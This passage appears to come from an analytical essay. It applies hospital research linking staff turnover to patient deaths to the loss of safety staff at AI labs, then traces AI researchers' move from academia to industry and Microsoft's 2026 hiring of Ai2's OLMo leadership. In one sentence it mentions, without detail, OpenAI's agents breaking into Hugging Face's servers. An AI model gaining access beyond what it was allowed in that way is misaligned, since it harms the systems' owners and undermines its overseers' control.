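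A badly run hospital may have high turnover and high death rates for years without the turnover causing the deaths. The researchers therefore compared each hospital with its own average for the same year. They also adjusted for the season, the patients' age and health, and the number of staff. The table shows the additional deaths within 30 days associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in turnover, which for nurses meant about 20 people leaving, according to BMJ Group's *Efforts to reduce staff turnover may improve patient care and hospital quality*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

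| Staff who left | Extra deaths per 100,000 admissions | Extra deaths per 100,000 emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 35 (24 to 45) | 52 (37 to 67) |
| Senior doctors | 14 (5 to 24) | 19 (6 to 33) |

The comparison accounts for the number of staff, so a shortage of nurses is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Moscelli and colleagues suggest that turnover also reduces a hospital's organizational memory and disrupts teamwork. But they found an association and did not prove a cause, since a sudden crisis at one hospital, such as a conflict with a new manager, could both drive nurses away and harm patients.

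The study found no significant link between turnover and deaths among patients admitted for planned treatment. One possible reason is that staff treating planned patients have time to read the notes and ask questions, while emergency staff depend more on knowing each other and the ward. Deaths after planned treatment are also rare, so the study might have missed a small effect.

*Pediatric Intensive Care Nurse Staffing Measures and Patient Outcomes* (2025) also linked higher turnover to worse outcomes, in 20 children's intensive care units at US academic hospitals. In 2022, a unit with turnover 10% above the median had about ten more complications per 10,000 patient-days than the usual 185, an increase of about 5%. The pandemic was straining both nurses and patients at the time, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

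These results apply only partly to AI laboratories. Like hospitals, AI developers rely on people who know how a complicated system usually behaves and who hand problems over to each other. If the difference between planned and emergency care holds for AI developers too, losing staff should harm scheduled pre-launch tests less than it harms the response to incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. This is a guess from hospital data, but companies could check it by comparing how long they take to contain incidents before and after a team leaves.

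Replacement nurses arrive with a license and standard training. AI safety testers have no comparable qualification, so an AI company may lose more with each departure. The English hospital organizations averaged at most about 1,600 nurses each, so 20 departures were little more than 1% of the nursing staff, whereas Uber and Microsoft took far larger shares of the staff at NREC and Inflection. Multiplying the hospital figures can't show the effect of losses that large, because the damage might grow faster than the number of departures once no experienced colleagues are left to help.

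Hospitals also count patient deaths within 30 days. An AI company that loses its testers may release a flawed model and learn of the harm much later, or never connect the harm to the departures. A similar study of AI companies would need incident reports in a common format from many companies and monthly records of who worked on safety.

### Where AI researchers work now

AI companies recruit the same people whom universities need to train the next generation and to check the companies' claims. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. The field grew over those years, so a smaller academic share does not necessarily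 mean fewer academics.

Pay is an obvious reason for researchers to leave universities for industry. The abstract of *Attention (and Money) Is All You Need* reports that the top 1% of publishing scientists in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that had grown fivefold since 2001. Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reported that by June 2025 some technology companies were offering new PhDs high six-figure or even seven-figure salaries. To match such an offer, a university would probably have to pay a new graduate several times what it pays its professors.

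Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. These researchers still disclosed some of their work, since a patent explains how an invention works, but the patent's owner can stop others from using the invention. Companies also have little reason to patent a discovery about how their own model fails.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested how companies find the people they hire by comparing researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar researchers whose papers it rejected. Publication raised the chance of moving to a top company within one to three years by two to six percentage points. Universities and public funders thus pay for research that helps companies decide whom to recruit.

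Researchers published less after moving to top companies. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that this leaves the public with about 1,000 fewer AI papers and 2,000 fewer papers in other areas of computer science each year. The 2015 argument over a "research drought" lacked this kind of comparison. The estimate is less certain than the one for hiring, because conference reviewers do not decide who takes a company's offer, and some of those who accepted may already have been losing interest in publishing. The totals also cover all kinds of AI research, so they do not show how many of the missing papers would have dealt with safety.

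### From the Allen Institute for AI to Microsoft

In 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft's late co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, lost much of a team in the way that NREC had in 2015. Ai2 builds a family of language models called OLMo and publishes their weights, training data, code and evaluation tools. Most companies that call their models open publish only the weights. Because OLMo's training data is public, an outside researcher who finds a dangerous answer can search for the texts from which the model might have learned it.

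Ai2 announced on March 12 that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Later that month, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported that he was going to Microsoft with Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had helped lead OLMo, and Krishna had led work on models that handle images as well as text. By May, at least ten people had moved, including the core of the OLMo team, according to GeekWire. Microsoft confirmed that they had joined the Superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, whom it had hired from Inflection two years earlier. Ai2 confirmed that the researchers had left but described the losses as "a small number of departures".

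The reports mention no purchase, license or payment to the institute, so this was a talent raid. Microsoft put the recruits to work on its own models, and there is little sign of the talent hoarding that Benkert and colleagues modeled.

Microsoft's offers were probably not the only reason the researchers left Ai2. The institute's main funder, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, was replacing its yearly budget for Ai2 with grants for individual proposals. People with knowledge of the situation told GeekWire that the foundation was expected to favor practical uses of AI over building open models. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2's programs for 2026 were fully funded, but people who wanted to train large models had reason to expect less support later, and some might have gone to another company if Microsoft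 had not hired them.

Ai2 recently lost part of its team but still has considerable resources. Noah Smith stayed and leads a $152 million project to build open AI models for science. Hajishirzi had helped lead the project, which started up a new computing cluster in May. The project's funders are the National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which itself hires teams from other organizations.

Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their faculty posts at the University of Washington, so they may go on teaching. This is better for students than a complete departure, but Gofman and Jin included partial departures in their count and still found an effect. If the same delay applies in Seattle, any fall in the number of AI startups would appear among students graduating between 2030 and 2032. The effect on Ai2 should show sooner, in whether its next language models are as capable as their rivals and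 whether it still publishes everything needed to inspect them.
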